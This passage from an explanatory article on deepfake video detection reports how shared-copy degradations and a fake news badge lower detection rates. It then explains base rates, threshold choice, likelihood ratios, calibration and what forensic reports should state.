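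| Treatment | Fakes called fake, language models (%) | AUC, seven other detectors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 | 51.4 |
| Conversion | 29.9 | 48.5 |
| Conversion and half resolution | 7.9 | 46.4 |
| Conversion and 8 frames per second | 19.8 | 49.7 |
| Conversion and a news badge | 14.0 | 49.1 |
| All of these | 1.4 | 47.3 |

After the full treatment, the language models called almost every clip real. Their balanced accuracy was still 47.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so a reader could not tell from that figure alone that they had nearly stopped detecting fakes. The news badge, a small made-up logo in the corner that leaves the rest of the picture unchanged, halved the share of fakes they caught. The models may have learned to associate such logos with genuine broadcasts.

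The average for the other detectors changed less, partly because it started near chance. ForgeLens, the best of them before sharing, fell from 61.6% to 35.6%, while DeCoF rose from 59.9% to 62.3%. A developer who chose between these two by testing clean files would have picked the one that did worse on shared copies. Forgers can also alter a clip deliberately to evade detection, so a detector that handles ordinary damage well may still fail against an attack.

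### The threshold and the base rate

Suppose a newsroom checks 10,000 clips, of which 100 are fake. Its detector has 95% recall and flags 5% of real clips by mistake. It catches 95 fakes and wrongly flags 5% of 9,900, or 495, real clips. Of the 590 flagged clips, only 95 are fake, or 16%. In general, if a share π of all clips is fake, recall is r and the false-alarm rate is f, the share of flagged clips that are fake is

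πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

If half the clips were fake, 95% of the clips the same detector flagged would be fake. Most benchmarks are closer to that balance than to the mix of clips a newsroom receives.

These error rates are realistic for a good detector under favourable conditions. At a 5% false alarm rate, the detector by Corvi and colleagues averaged 94.5% recall over 15 generators, though only 72.9% on Hotshot-XL. A stricter threshold often helps when fakes are rare. If it cut false alarms to 1% and recall to 80%, the newsroom's detector would flag 179 clips, of which 80 (45%) would be fake, but it would miss 15 more fakes than before.

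The default threshold of 0.5 is often a bad choice on new material. Corvi and colleagues retrained an image detector called DMID on their Pyramid Flow fakes. Its AUC was 98.3%, almost the same as their own detector's 98.5%, but its balanced accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 94.3% for theirs. At a threshold that gave 5% false alarms, DMID would have caught 93.6% of the fakes, for a balanced accuracy of about 94%. Most of the gap in balanced accuracy therefore came from using 0.5 as the threshold.

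Developers should set the detector's threshold using videos like those it will check. If it will check phone footage from a messaging app, for example, they should use real phone footage and fakes that have all been sent through that app. They should fix the threshold before the final test and use the same one for every generator, because the generator is usually unknown in a real case.

The number of real clips in the test set limits how low a false-alarm rate testers can claim. If a detector flags none of 300 independent real clips, the true rate could still be about 1%, since the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/300. Ten segments cut from one recording don't count as ten independent clips.

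### Likelihood ratios

A yes-or-no verdict discards the difference between a score just above the threshold and one far above it. Forensic scientists often express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio instead. For a detector's score s, it is

LR = p(s | fake) / p(s | real)

This compares how often fakes and real clips get a score like this one. An LR of 20 means that the score is 20 times as likely if the clip is fake, and an LR of 1 means that it is no help. To get the odds that the clip is fake, multiply the LR by the odds before the test:

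odds after = LR × odds before

In the newsroom, the odds before the test were 1 to 99. A flag has an LR of 0.95/0.05 = 19, so it raises the odds to 19 to 99, a probability of 16%, as before. The examiner estimates the LR. The investigator or the court normally judges the odds before the test, using other evidence such as who posted the clip and whether other cameras recorded the event.

The likelihood ratio (LR) for a flag is an average over all scores above the threshold. Suppose the LR for flagged clips as a whole is 19, but 2% of fakes and 2% of real clips score just above the threshold. A score in that range has an LR of 1, so reporting 19 for a clip in that range would badly overstate the evidence.

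Calibration turns raw scores into usable LRs. A common method fits two numbers, a and b, to labelled clips that resemble the case:

ln LR = a·s + b − ln(n_fake / n_real)

Here a·s + b is the fitted log-odds that a clip is fake, and the last term corrects for the numbers of fake and real clips, n_fake and n_real, used for the fit. If a is positive, calibration leaves the ranking of clips and the AUC unchanged, so it can't fix a detector that ranks clips badly.

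The usual conversion turns a raw score of 2 into an 88% probability that a clip is fake. If the detector was well calibrated on equal numbers of real and fake clips, this score corresponds to an LR of e², or about 7.4. At the newsroom's odds of 1 fake clip to 99 real ones, the probability that the clip is fake is about 7%, so printing "88% fake" in a report would be seriously misleading.

On RA-Bench, average recall is 2.8% to 7.5% at a 5% false alarm rate, so a flag has a likelihood ratio (LR) of about 0.6 to 1.5, which is next to no evidence. The best single result, ForgeLens on a fast version of Wan2.2, gives an LR of 5. A low score is also weak evidence that a clip is real if the clip could have come from a generator the detector has never been tested on.

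### What a report should state

An examiner who uses a detector in a case should report enough for someone else to repeat the test and challenge it:

- The file's origin, codec, resolution, frame rate and length, and whether it is an original or a shared copy.
- The two explanations under comparison. "A phone recorded this clip and someone sent it through a messaging app" is easier to test than "the clip is real".
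- The detector's version and weights, and how it selected, cropped and resized the frames.
- The real and fake clips used for calibration and testing, including the generators, and how they differ from the case.
- Recall and false-alarm rates on those clips, with confidence intervals and separate results for each generator.
- The likelihood ratio and its uncertainty, along with any result from another method that points the other way.

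If the examiner has no test clips that resemble the case, they have no sound basis for a likelihood ratio and should report the detector's result as inconclusive. If they have suitable clips, they might write, "A score this high is about 20 times as likely for fakes from the generators we tested as for real phone footage shared through the same app."
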